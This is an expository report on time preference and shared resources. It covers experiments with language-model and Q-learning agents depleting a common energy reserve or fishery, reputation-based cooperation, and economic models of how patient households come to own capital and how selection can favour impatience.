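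The patient hospitals can tolerate free riders because free riders do not use up the model, whereas in a fishery an impatient outsider would keep catching the fish that others had left. But each free rider reduces the pooled data, so the remaining members need more patience to keep contributing. If the seven patient hospitals had discount factors of 0.45, they would be patient enough to sustain an agreement among ten hospitals but not among seven, and nobody would contribute.

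Differences in cost have a similar effect. In an agreement among all ten, a hospital with cost c needs a discount factor of at least (c − 1)/9. If its records are easy enough to prepare that c is below 1, it will contribute without any agreement. If c is 8, it needs a discount factor of 0.78, and if c is above 10, no amount of patience is enough. A free rider may therefore be just as patient as the contributors but have records that cost more to prepare.

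The members could also give each round's model only to the hospitals that contributed to it. Contributing would then bring an immediate gain of 6, and free-riding would bring nothing, so even a completely impatient hospital would contribute. The members would need a way to check how much data each hospital used, which is difficult when the records never leave the hospital.

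## Language-model agents drawing on a shared reserve

The agents in Commons Harvest had to deplete their map many times before they learned anything from scarcity. A language model's training data includes text about overfishing, so the model could in principle limit its harvest from the first round. Several experiments from 2026 test whether language-model agents do this. In each experiment, all members of a group receive the same instructions about the future, so the evidence comes only from groups with a shared planning horizon.

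### Four producers and one reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of one model a shared reserve of electricity. Each agent manages a small producer that needs 10 kWh every night. By day it has a surplus of 7.25 kWh, which it can keep in its own battery or put into the reserve. The surplus is 2.75 kWh less than the agent needs each night, a shortfall of 11 kWh for the group. Each agent can request electricity from the reserve, switch off up to 3 kWh of demand, or import expensive electricity from the grid.

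The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts with 30. If it contains S kWh and its capacity is K, it gains

rS(1 − S/K)

each day, where r is the regeneration rate. It gains most when it is half full and nothing when it is full or empty. Heavy use also wears down its capacity slightly.

Each agent's prompt contains an instruction to keep its own supply running "for as long as the run lasts" and a warning that heavy use lowers future capacity for everyone, including that agent. It contains no request to cooperate. An agent sees its own meter, the current reserve and the expected gain. It doesn't see the other agents' requests, any record of earlier rounds, or the length of the run, which is 24 rounds. The agents can't communicate.

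Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each condition ten times with each of three models. They measured depletion by the reserve gap, which is the average fraction by which the reserve fell short of half its capacity, the level at which it is most productive. Rounds at or above that level count as zero.

| Regeneration rate | Largest daily gain | Gap, GPT-5.4-mini | Gap, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Gap, Grok-4.3 |
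|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.917 | 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.733 | 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.667 | 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 0.611 | 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The agents preserved the reserve when it could replace the 11 kWh they needed, and overused it in both conditions where it couldn't. For each model, all ten runs at a rate of 0.667 had larger gaps than all ten at 0.733. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 runs into two groups of ten, so chance would produce this separation about five times in a million. The same complete separation appeared at 0.611, and in a further test that combined faster regeneration with higher demand. After correction for all nine comparisons, the largest p-value was about 0.00005. There is little doubt that the differences are real for these models under this prompt, but other models or prompts might give different results.

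### How overuse defeated the agents' own goal

At the lowest regeneration rate, the group needed 11 kWh a night and the reserve could supply 9.17 kWh indefinitely. The agents could have closed the gap by each switching off about 0.46 kWh a night, less than a sixth of their flexible demand. Over 24 nights, this would have cut the group's use by less than 50 kWh.

If every agent instead stores its whole surplus and requests all the electricity it still lacks, the study's equations imply that the reserve supplies everyone in full for 13 nights and runs out on the fourteenth. From then on the group is 11 kWh short every night, and by the end it has gone without about 110 kWh. The later cut is six times as large as the small early one the agents avoided.

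The real runs followed this pattern. In the first twelve rounds, total requests averaged 1.21 times the largest daily gain, with model averages ranging from 1.04 to 1.48. At the lowest rate, the agents effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs. This happened on average in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. Between 93% and 99% of grid imports came in the second half of the run.

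Only contributions can restart an empty reserve. But when one agent contributes during the day, all four can request from that contribution the same night, so no agent has much reason to contribute first.

The import figures understate the harm. Grok's agents were about 110 kWh short once the reserve was empty, but they imported only 28 kWh on average. They must have met most of the shortfall by switching off demand, which the study's three measures of physical damage do not include.

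### Short sight or self-interest

To find out what kind of user would behave like this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks. In one, a planner chooses a single rule for all four users to maximise their combined discounted welfare. In the other, each user maximises only its own discounted welfare. In both, a kWh of imports is treated as twice as bad as a kWh switched off.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon in rounds | Gap with selfish users, rate 0.667 | Gap with selfish users, rate 0.611 | Gap with a planner |
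|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0 |
| 0.91 | 11 | 0.211 | 0.440 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 12.5 | 0.042 | 0.326 | 0 |
| 0.93 | 14 | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within the range of discount factors shown here, the reserve runs low only when users are both selfish and relatively impatient. Selfish users with a discount factor of 0.94 preserve it, and so does a planner with a discount factor of 0.90. However, in the test that combined faster regeneration with higher demand, even this planner let the reserve fall slightly short, with a gap of 0.021. A planner that ignored the future altogether would drain the reserve, because switching off demand brings no benefit in the same round.

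Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the models acted like impatient optimisers. GPT's gaps fall between those of selfish users with discount factors of 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's between 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's near 0.90. They stress that they compared outcomes and didn't measure a discount factor inside the models.

Even that comparison may overstate how far ahead Grok plans. A rule of requesting whatever one lacks, without planning, gives gaps of about 0.36 and 0.58 in the two conditions, almost exactly Grok's figures. The benchmark with a discount factor of 0.90 gives the same gaps, apparently because its users already take all they need, and users with a lower discount factor could take no more. Grok's behaviour therefore fits any discount factor up to about 0.90. GPT showed some restraint, requesting about 6% less than the rule would in the first twelve rounds, and its reserve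 lasted several rounds longer.

The further test with faster regeneration and higher demand is also evidence against the idea that the models have a fixed degree of patience. Selfish users with a discount factor of 0.90 would have had a gap of 0.193 in this test, but the models' gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72. To match those gaps, the benchmark's users would have to be much less patient than in the main conditions.

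Other explanations don't require the agents to be short-sighted. If an agent doesn't know how long the run will last and thinks each round has a 10% chance of being the last, it should behave as if its discount factor were 0.90, even if it cares about later rounds as much as the current one. The agents also had no record that would have shown them the reserve was falling. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve regrows, and failure to coordinate could each produce the same result.

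High reasoning effort helped only Gemini, cutting its gap from 0.455 to 0.102 at the lowest regeneration rate. The gaps for GPT and Grok grew, but by amounts small enough to be chance. Gemini evidently planned better with more effort, which supports failed foresight as an explanation for that model but not for the others.

### GovSim's doubling fish stock

The best-known commons test for language models is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its main setting is a fishery, which *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) also uses. In a 12-month game, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and each agent decides how much to catch every month. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently. Otherwise the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons.

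Agents fishing a shared lake can each land 120 tons in a year if they catch half the stock each month, 10 tons each, because the lake refills every time. If they take everything in the first month, each gets 20 tons and nothing afterwards. In experiments from 2024, most groups of language models failed to preserve the resource. They did significantly better when their instructions led them to reason about what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

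A collapse in this fishery is weaker evidence about the agents' foresight than a collapse in the energy reserve. An agent that overfishes bears only a share of the damage, as in the four-player stock at the start of this report. For each extra ton it catches, the group loses 2 tons next month, or 0.4 tons each if all five share the loss equally. A selfish agent would therefore gain from overfishing even if it valued next month as highly as this month, unless the others reacted.

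### Better reasoning without a longer horizon

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) changed how agents reason about GovSim but kept the game's length the same. Five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, played without communicating. The table shows how much of the 12 rounds their resource survived, on average, in the fishery and two similar scenarios.

| What the prompt asks for | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
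|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action now | 46.5% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| Predict the others, then respond | 63.3% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Work out how the group should divide the task | 99.0% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

The last row shows results for Yuan and colleagues' own method. Each agent works out whether the group shares one pool and whether what one member takes becomes unavailable to the others, then takes the share that this implies. Groups using this method harvested an average of 400 units across the three scenarios, compared with 207 for groups that predicted each other's actions. A steady sustainable harvest would yield 600.

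Predicting what the others would do often made things worse. An agent that expected the others to harvest heavily had a reason to harvest first, and because all five agents were copies of one model, they tended to reach that conclusion together. Prediction can therefore make a resource run out sooner, even when the agents understand how it regrows.

Yuan and colleagues also kept the pool at 100 units and increased the number of agents. Some agents in the larger groups understood regrowth but forgot that they had company. They calculated that a half-empty pool refills completely, so each asked for half the pool, however many others were fishing. With 100 agents, four of the seven ways of reasoning that the researchers tested left more than a fifth of agents asking for at least that much in the first round. Groups using the new method divided the sustainable harvest by the number of agents,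 and survived equally well with 5 or 20 agents in the fishery and pasture. (What happens when users choose among hundreds of agents is a matter for "When selection favours the impatient".)

### One bad round in 120

Because surviving 12 rounds doesn't show that a group can survive indefinitely, Yuan and colleagues also ran games of 120 rounds. In the fishery, agents using their method kept the pool full until the last few rounds, then emptied it. They knew when the game would end, and fish left afterwards had no value to them. Groups using the two strongest alternative methods depleted their pools earlier.

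Groups did worse in the harder scenarios, where half the runs had ended by round 12 in the pasture and by round 28 in the pollution scenario. These groups harvested almost exactly the sustainable amount in most rounds, then took nearly everything in a single round. In that round, the agents still divided the pool by the number of harvesters, but they divided the whole pool instead of the half that would regrow.

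With 100 units and five agents, the mistake means taking 20 units instead of 10. If one agent makes it, 40 units remain and regrow to 80. If four make it, 10 remain and regrow to 20. The pool collapses only when all five make the mistake in the same round. Independent mistakes would rarely coincide, which suggests that similar reasoning makes copies of a model fail together as well as cooperate.

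If the chance of collapse is the same in every round, these results imply that it is about 6% in the pasture scenario and 2.5% in the pollution scenario. It would have to be below 0.6% for the resource to have an even chance of lasting 120 rounds. As with the last apple in Commons Harvest, agents that expected their partners to fail to hold back this often would have less reason to conserve, so unreliable restraint can reduce how far ahead it is useful for any agent to plan.

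### Q-learners in the same lake

Bharadwaj and colleagues put Q-learners in a simplified version of the fishery. All had a discount factor of 0.9, so patience doesn't explain any difference in their results. An ordinary Q-learner is a naive learner that tries to increase its own catch. A Kant-Q learner updates its estimates only after months in which every agent requested the same amount, so it learns which request would be best if everyone made it.

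After training, the agents played GovSim's 12 months from a full lake. Equality is again 1 minus the Gini coefficient.

| Five learners | Average request from a full lake | Months survived | Catch per agent | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learners | 48.4 tons | 1 | 20 tons | 0.90 |
| Q-learners paid the group's average catch, 50% random requests in training | 0.2 tons | 12 | 2 tons | 0.84 |
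| The same, 10% random requests | 9.4 tons | 12 | 113 tons | 0.70 |
| Kant-Q, each agent explores separately | 26.2 tons | 5.4 | 50 tons | 0.95 |
| Kant-Q, all agents explore together | 10.0 tons | 12 | 120 tons | 1.00 |

The ordinary learners emptied the lake in the first month, despite an effective horizon of ten months. They had little reason to conserve during training, because a learner that left fish in the lake would often have seen others take them. Half of each agent's training requests were random, and these averaged about 21 tons, so the other four agents would together have requested at least 42 tons a month on average, even if all their other requests were zero.

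The same noise may explain the result in the second row. Learners that valued the group's catch learned to take almost nothing while the random requests of others used up the sustainable harvest, and they continued to take almost nothing when those requests stopped. With less randomness in training, they caught nearly as much as possible, but some took far more than others because the reward depended only on the group's total.

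Kant-Q reached the ideal result with 5 agents and with 200, but only when the agents agreed beforehand on a shared source of random numbers, which made them all try the same request each month. When they explored separately, their requests rarely matched, so they learned very little. A single agent that always overfished would cause a similar problem, since Kant-Q learners neither detect nor punish it. The method suits copies of one system whose owner controls them all.

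It also needs some patience. A ton that everyone leaves in the lake doubles by the next month unless the lake is full, so restraint as a common rule is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above 0.5. Below that, a Kant-Q learner would conclude that everyone should empty the lake at once.

### Setting a horizon by instruction

Researchers can give a language model a planning horizon by describing one in its prompt. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether this works, though its main game has no shared resource. In each round, agents meet in random pairs, and one of them can give up an amount c to provide the other with a larger benefit b. No pair meets twice, so no agent can repay a gift directly. An agent that gives in one round is on the receiving side in the next.

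Giving can still benefit an agent if a good reputation brings gifts from others. An agent that gives loses c now and can expect b one round later, so it should give if its discount factor γ is at least c/b. If b is five times c, a discount factor of 0.2 is enough. Giving builds a reputation only if others learn who gave. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared agents that could publicly comment on how others had treated them with agents that could not.

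The table shows how often agents gave when the game had no fixed end and the discount factor was 0.99.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

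Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models and the rest as chat models. Without gossip, none of the reasoning models ever gave, even though the stated discount factor made them very patient. This was sensible, because defecting could not damage their reputations. Telling an agent to be patient affects its behavior only where it can see how its present choice will change its future.

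Zhu and colleagues varied the discount factor in the game with gossip and found that cooperation generally rose with it, especially among reasoning models. Those models' written reflections explicitly took the discount factor into account in assessing whether giving would benefit them in the long run. Reasoning models mostly defected, even with gossip, in games with a known number of rounds, where selfish agents have no reason to give.

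Chat models were harder to steer, and some cooperated at high rates even in games with a known end, where giving did not serve their own interests. A chat model's restraint is therefore weaker evidence of planning ahead, because the model might have cooperated under any stated horizon.

### How stated patience differs from trained patience

A Q-learner's discount factor is part of its learning rule, so the learner doesn't have to interpret it, but it can learn to avoid depletion only after experiencing it. A language model reads its discount factor in the task description, and it can misunderstand the number, work out its implications incorrectly, or fail to act on what it implies.

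Giving an agent a horizon through instructions is faster than training it to have one. Judging by the scores in the donation game, each agent made only about four decisions as a potential giver, although the agents were told the game had no end. Those that cooperated were therefore responding to a future they had read about but mostly never reached. A learner trained by trial and error on games that short would have had much less reason to give near the end. The prompt's writer can also change the horizon between calls, whereas changing a trained learner's discount factor usually requires more training. The language-model shapers discussed in "Agents that plan for how others will learn" got their longer horizon through training.

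Agents in the energy experiment were told to keep running for as long as the run lasted. This vague horizon did not produce restraint when electricity was scarce, and it is unclear whether a precise one would have worked better. Repeating the experiment with a stated discount factor of 0.95, or with a known run of 200 rounds, would help distinguish short-sightedness from uncertainty about when the run ends.

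Researchers could also easily use instructions to create a mixed group, for example by telling two of the four agents to ignore the future, but none of the four studies did this. Zhu and colleagues came closest when they added an agent that always defected and never commented on others. The other agents gave it less and less as its reputation spread. With most models, two defectors who praised each other and spread false criticism also ended up worse off than the honest agents.

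Those defectors followed a fixed rule, so they were not necessarily impatient. Their victims could also refuse to donate to a particular recipient, a defence that a commons rarely provides. For example, fishers who leave fish in a lake can't reserve them for neighbours with good reputations.

### Agents on one prepaid account

Software agents that pay for their model calls from one prepaid account share a stock that doesn't regrow. Each call uses some credit, and when the credit runs out, all the agents stop, including those that spent little.

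In an invented example of the conflict, five agents share $100 of credit, and each receives one task per round. A quick attempt costs $1 and succeeds 70% of the time, while a careful one costs $2 and succeeds 90% of the time.

| How the agents work | Rounds until the credit runs out | Tasks each careful agent completes | Tasks each quick agent completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quick | 20 | – | 14 |
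| One careful, four quick | 16.7 | 15 | 11.7 |
| All careful | 10 | 9 | – |

Each agent completes more tasks by being careful, whatever the others do, but all five complete fewer if they are all careful than if none are. Because the totals weight early and late tasks equally, even perfectly patient agents face this dilemma. Telling the agents to think about the long run would not solve it unless they also cared about one another's tasks or could penalise overspending.

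Topping up the account automatically would keep the agents running, but they would have no reason to economise, and the owner would pay the difference. If each agent had its own $20 instead, a careful agent would complete 9 tasks and a quick one 14, so any agent with a discount factor above about 0.88 would choose to be quick. A less patient agent would still spend heavily, but only from its own credit.

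## Private ownership and the rise of the most patient

Separate fish stocks, like separate prepaid accounts, limit the harm from heavy use to the user responsible. They also reverse the ranking of the two users in the Levhari–Mirman fishery. A sole owner with discount factor β catches the fraction 1 − αβ of its stock each year. For α = 0.5, the stock settles at αβ, so the steady catch is αβ(1 − αβ).

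A patient owner with β = 0.9 therefore lands 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 a year, and an impatient one with β = 0.5 lands 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The impatient owner catches more in the first two years and less in every later year. On a shared stock, the same patient user landed 0.045 and the impatient one 0.110.

Two full stocks hold twice as many fish as one, so a fairer comparison splits the original fishery in half. The steady catches are then 0.124 for the patient user and 0.094 for the impatient one. The impatient user would refuse this split, because it could no longer take 57% of the whole unfished stock in the first year. It needs just over 70% of the fishery to do as well as before by its own discounted standard. The patient user needs only about 21%, so both benefit if the impatient user gets three-quarters of the fishery and the patient user gets one-quarter.

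In this calculation, the impatient user keeps its part of the fishery forever. If owners can sell their parts, an impatient owner may end up with nothing.

### Ramsey's conjecture

In *On Ramsey's conjecture*, Mitra and Sorger (2013) trace this idea to the last page of a 1928 paper on saving by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and economist. Ramsey expected society to split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". In the modern version, the most patient households end up owning all the capital (the machines, buildings and other assets that firms use in production), and everyone else lives on wages.

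Households in the model have different discount factors. Each one works, earns the same wage, and may own capital that it rents to firms, but it cannot borrow. Households live forever, which makes them more like families than individuals. They foresee all future prices, so they have nothing to learn.

A household that saves one unit this year has 1 + r units next year, where r is the interest rate. If it would otherwise consume the same amount in both years, it values the saved unit at β(1 + r). It therefore adds to its wealth when β(1 + r) is above 1 and spends some of it when β(1 + r) is below 1. Its wealth stays constant when

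r = 1/β − 1.

For β = 0.94, this rate is 6.4%. For β = 0.91, it is 9.9%.

Capital earns less as it becomes more plentiful. While the interest rate is above 6.4%, the household with β = 0.94 keeps saving, which adds capital and pushes the rate down. Once the rate reaches 6.4%, that household maintains its wealth. The other household would need 9.9% to do the same, so it spends its wealth until none is left.

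In *Markov Perfect Equilibria in the Ramsey Model*, Pichler and Sorger (2006) calculate that, with these two discount factors, the patient household owns 12.09 units of capital in the long run and the impatient one owns none. Their equations imply a wage of 1.22 a year. At these prices, a small household with β = 0.91, log utility and 6.04 units of capital would begin by spending 2.22 a year, cut its spending by about 3% each year and exhaust its capital after 19 years. With a smaller difference in patience, at β = 0.93, the household would still exhaust its capital, but only after 40 years.

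The patient household owns all the capital, but even its dominance in resources is incomplete. It consumes 1.99 a year, or 62% of total consumption, while the impatient household consumes 1.22.

### From a steady state to every starting point

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved the conjecture for an economy in a steady state. As Mitra and Sorger explain, he ruled out borrowing and showed that only one constant equilibrium exists, in which the most patient household owns everything and the others consume exactly their wages. His result leaves open whether an economy that starts with a different distribution of wealth ever reaches that equilibrium.

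Mitra and Sorger prove that if time is continuous, as in Ramsey's own model, and one household is more patient than all the others, that household owns all the capital from some finite date onward, whatever the initial distribution. Prices, wealth and consumption then converge to their values in Becker's steady state.

The result is less reliable when households decide once per period. Robert Becker and Ciprian Foias showed in 1987 that every impatient household repeatedly runs out of capital, but it can rebuild some wealth in between. Michael Stern constructed an example in which an impatient household's capital does not converge to zero. Mitra and Sorger cite another example in which even the most patient household repeatedly has no capital.

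Swings in the interest rate can cause this. If saving pays 20% this year, a household with β = 0.91 values a saved unit at 0.91 × 1.2 = 1.09, so it has a reason to save, although it will spend the money when the return falls. Becker and Foias found that wealth does end up with the most patient household if more capital always raises the total income from capital. Mitra and Sorger's continuous-time proof does not need that condition.

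### Loans make the division sharper

A ban on borrowing protects impatient households in the long run, although it keeps them from spending as much as they would like now. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* (Becker, Borissov and Dubey, 2015) models households that can borrow against their wages for the next N periods. In the steady state, every household except the most patient one owes as much as the rules allow. The most patient household owns all the capital and is owed all the debt.

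Their equations give a simple formula for what the others can consume. With wage w and a most patient household whose discount factor is β₁, each debtor consumes

wβ₁^N

per period and pays the rest of its wage as interest. If β₁ is 0.94 and each period is a year, a household that can borrow against one year's wages consumes 94% of its wage. With ten years' wages as the limit, it consumes 54%, and with fifty years' wages less than 5%. Total consumption stays the same, so the most patient household gains everything that the debtors lose.

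Mitra and Sorger cite Truman Bewley's 1982 result that in an economy with no borrowing limit, the consumption of all but the most patient households falls to zero after a finite time. The less patient households chose this path, borrowing because they valued the early spending more. Agents in the fishery bargains also traded early catches for later ones, but here the market enforces the later payments.

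### Owners large enough to move prices

The conjecture assumes that every household treats the interest rate as beyond its control. Sorger (2002), in *On the long-run distribution of capital in the Ramsey model*, questioned this assumption because a household that owns all the capital in an economy influences the return on it. If households account for this influence, less patient ones can keep some wealth forever.

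When a household adds a unit of capital, it lowers the return on all the capital it already owns but raises wages, including its own. A large owner loses more on its capital than it gains in wages, so it stops saving while the interest rate is still above the threshold at which it would otherwise stop. A small owner gains more in wages than it loses on its capital, so it keeps some capital even when the rate is below its threshold. With discount factors of 0.94 and 0.91, the interest rate settles at about 8.1%, between the two households' thresholds of 6.4% and 9.9%.

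Pichler and Sorger computed the long-run wealth of both households with and without this strategic behaviour. The last column assumes that each household bases its saving on how much capital both of them currently own.

| Discount factors | Capital if both take prices as given | Capital if both consider their effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 and 0.92 | 10.41 and 0 | 5.62 and 4.08 |
| 0.94 and 0.91 | 12.09 and 0 | 7.16 and 2.58 |
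| 0.95 and 0.90 | 14.21 and 0 | 8.69 and 1.14 |

In the middle column, one household ends up with all the wealth if the two differ at all in patience. In the last column, wealth varies gradually with patience, and the more patient household was richer in every case that Pichler and Sorger tried. These figures are for two households, such as two countries or two powerful groups. With thousands of equal-sized households of each type, one household's saving would barely affect prices, so the price-taking result would be more accurate.

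### Newcomers, taxes and acquired patience

New households can also prevent the most patient from owning everything. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models an economy that households with no wealth keep joining. If firms can substitute capital for labour and utility has a standard form, the economy has a single long-run equilibrium. Depending on conditions, either the most patient households own all the capital in it or some less patient ones own part of it too.

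A likely reason is that newcomers need capital to work with but bring none. Existing owners must therefore keep adding to the stock, and they do so only if the interest rate stays above the level at which the most patient would just maintain their wealth. If it stays at 7%, for example, households with β = 0.95 or 0.94 accumulate wealth, but one with β = 0.91 still runs its wealth down. Bouché and Pakhnin show that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move an economy from the first kind of equilibrium to the second.

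A progressive income tax, which taxes richer households' last unit of income at a higher rate, can have a similar effect. Sorger found that it allows infinitely many steady states in which every household owns capital. Suppose capital earns 11% before tax. If a rich, patient household pays 42% on its last unit of income and a poorer, impatient one pays 10%, their after-tax returns are 6.4% and 9.9%. Those are the rates at which households with discount factors of 0.94 and 0.91 maintain their wealth, so neither grows richer relative to the other.

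All these models fix each household's patience at the start. *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution* (Hayashi, 2019) lets households pay to become more patient. Those that start with enough wealth and patience invest in becoming more patient, save more, and keep increasing their consumption in the long run. In this model, differences in wealth can therefore both cause and result from differences in patience.

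Some data on countries are broadly consistent with Ramsey's argument. *Cross-country variation in patience, persistent current account imbalances and the external wealth* combines international surveys of patience with records of trade and foreign assets. Countries with more patient people tend to build up foreign wealth and run lasting current account surpluses, which means they lend more to the rest of the world than they borrow. This is a correlation, and no country is close to owning everything.

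### Whose patience sets the rate of extraction

A privately owned natural resource is also an asset, so the same reasoning can apply to how fast its owners use it up. *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources* (Borissov and Pakhnin, 2016) compares two ways of owning an exhaustible resource such as oil. In the model, firms combine the resource with capital and labour, technology improves at a steady rate, and extraction costs nothing. Citizens all have log utility but different discount factors.

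Under private ownership, citizens can buy parts of the deposit as well as capital. The price of the resource must then rise at the interest rate. If it rose more slowly, owners would gain by selling the resource and buying capital, and if it rose faster, nobody would want to hold capital. In time, the most patient citizens own both assets. They extract a share 1 − β₁ of the remaining stock each year, where β₁ is the highest discount factor.

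Under public ownership, every citizen gets an equal share of the income from the resource, and a majority vote sets each year's rate of extraction. A citizen with discount factor β_j who considers a rate ε weighs higher income now against less of the resource in every later year. In Borissov and Pakhnin's model, this amounts to choosing ε to maximise

log ε + [β_j/(1 − β_j)] log(1 − ε),

which gives ε = 1 − β_j. Each citizen prefers rates closer to its own ideal, so the citizen with the median discount factor, β_med, decides the vote. The public extracts 1 − β_med a year.

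Suppose a country has five citizens with discount factors of 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The last row of the table shows the result if all five can take freely from one pool. That row comes from the fishery formula with no regrowth, not from Borissov and Pakhnin's model, so the comparison is only rough.

| Who controls the resource | Share extracted each year | Share left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
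| Private owners, in the long run | 3% | 54% |
| The public, by majority vote | 10% | 12% |
| Nobody | 38% | Less than 0.01% |

Slower extraction also leads to faster growth. In both regimes, long-run growth is

(1 + λ)^(1/(1 − a)) × β^(b/(1 − a)) − 1,

where λ is the rate of technical progress, a is capital's share of income and b is the resource's share. The relevant β is the highest discount factor under private ownership and the median one under public ownership. With λ = 1%, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the example economy grows by 1.0% a year under private ownership and shrinks by 0.1% under public ownership. If most citizens shared the highest discount factor, the two regimes would grow at the same rate.

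Public ownership works this way only if nobody can store the resource privately. In the example, the price of oil rises about 8% a year faster than money invested at the interest rate, so a patient citizen would gain by buying oil and holding it, which Borissov and Pakhnin's model does not allow. The most patient citizens still end up with all the capital under public ownership, because citizens can buy and sell capital.

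Private ownership makes incomes less equal. If one citizen in five owns all the assets, the Gini coefficient for income is 0.32 under private ownership and 0.24 under public ownership. Borissov and Pakhnin consider a case in which inequality causes unrest, people come to doubt that they will keep what they own, and everyone gives less weight to the future. In the example, private owners would extract faster than the public if unrest lowered discount factors by more than about 7% under private ownership and not at all under public ownership.

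A tax on income from capital could reduce that risk. If the government shares the revenue equally among citizens, the tax changes neither the long-run rate of extraction nor long-run growth. A rate of one-third would make incomes in the example as equal as they are under public ownership, and private owners would still extract 3% a year.

Borissov and Pakhnin assume that owners can divide the resource into separate parcels, and they explicitly exclude common pools such as an oil reservoir under several owners' land. The most patient citizen can conserve their parcel because nobody else can extract from it. If fish swam between parcels, the owners would again face the problem of the shared fishery.

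## When selection favours the impatient

In the ownership models, the most patient citizens end up with all the capital, but they do not become more numerous. For that, there must be a process that makes some types multiply, such as births, imitation, or customers switching from one product to another. Whether that process favours patient types depends largely on whether other people react to their patience.

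### Selection when nobody else reacts

Natural selection favours preferences that lead to more descendants. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, treats patience as an inherited trait and asks which trades between survival now and survival later leave a gene's long-run success unchanged. In evolutionary equilibrium, people are indifferent to exactly those trades.

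If the later benefit goes to the same person and the population is not growing, delay alone is no reason to discount it. A benefit that goes to a daughter one generation later counts half as much, because she carries half of her mother's genes. Rogers uses a generation length of 28.9 years, taken from population records for Taiwan in 1906. Halving a benefit's value over that time means a discount rate of about 2.4% a year, or an effective horizon of roughly 42 years.

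Age matters too, because people can expect fewer future children as they grow older. Rogers calculates that a 20-year-old woman should value a survival benefit that arrives when she is 40 about half as much as the same benefit now. He predicts that older adults will be more patient.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, accept his basic insight but show that his figure of about 2% does not follow. This is partly because the figure relies on a kind of transfer between generations that need not occur. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, find that selection favours steeper discounting when some risks to survival affect the whole population at once.

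In all this work, a decision affects only the person who makes it and their relatives, so impatience can spread only if the future really is worth less to that family. Impatience has a further advantage when other people treat the impatient differently.

### Farmers and Sheriffs

Levine, Modica and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Impatience*, built a game to show this advantage. It has no shared resource. Farmers grow wheat, and Sheriffs live partly by threatening them. Everyone starts a round with one bushel, and players meet at random. When a Farmer meets a Sheriff, the round runs as follows:

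1. The Sheriff observes the Farmer's discount factor, spends some wheat on the means of punishment, and demands a payment.
2. The Farmer plants some wheat, eats the rest, and decides whether to pay.
3. In the next period, the Farmer harvests, receives an extra gain g from the meeting (a landlord's protection, for example), and hands over any payment.
4. If the Farmer has not paid, the Sheriff destroys some of the Farmer's wealth one period later.

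Because punishment comes a period after payment, a Farmer with discount factor δ gives it only δ times as much weight. Facing a threatened loss of L, the Farmer pays a demand d only if

d ≤ δL.

The Sheriff therefore demands exactly δL. For any given threat, this demand is smaller when the Farmer is impatient. The Sheriff also spends less on threatening a Farmer who will pay little.

The table applies the formulas of Levine and colleagues to an example. A Farmer who plants k bushels harvests √k, a Sheriff who spends k bushels can destroy √(2k), and g is 1. The Sheriff is fully patient.

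| Bushels per round | Farmer with δ = 1 | Farmer with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer plants | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Farmer's harvest minus the wheat planted | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Sheriff spends on punishment | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Loss the Sheriff threatens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Payment the Sheriff demands | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Farmer's total without a Sheriff | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Farmer's total with a Sheriff | 1.25 | 1.94 |

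Levine and colleagues assume that reproduction depends on total wheat, with no discount for delay. An impatient Farmer plants too little and loses about 0.06 bushels every round, but saves 0.75 bushels whenever a Sheriff turns up. Impatient Farmers therefore leave more offspring than patient ones if more than one meeting in twelve is with a Sheriff, and fewer if Sheriffs are rarer than that.

Sheriffs face no such trade-off. Selection always favours patience among them because a patient Sheriff invests more in punishment and collects more. In this example, a fully patient Sheriff makes a net gain of 0.5 bushels from a patient Farmer, compared with 0.375 for a Sheriff with a discount factor of 0.5.

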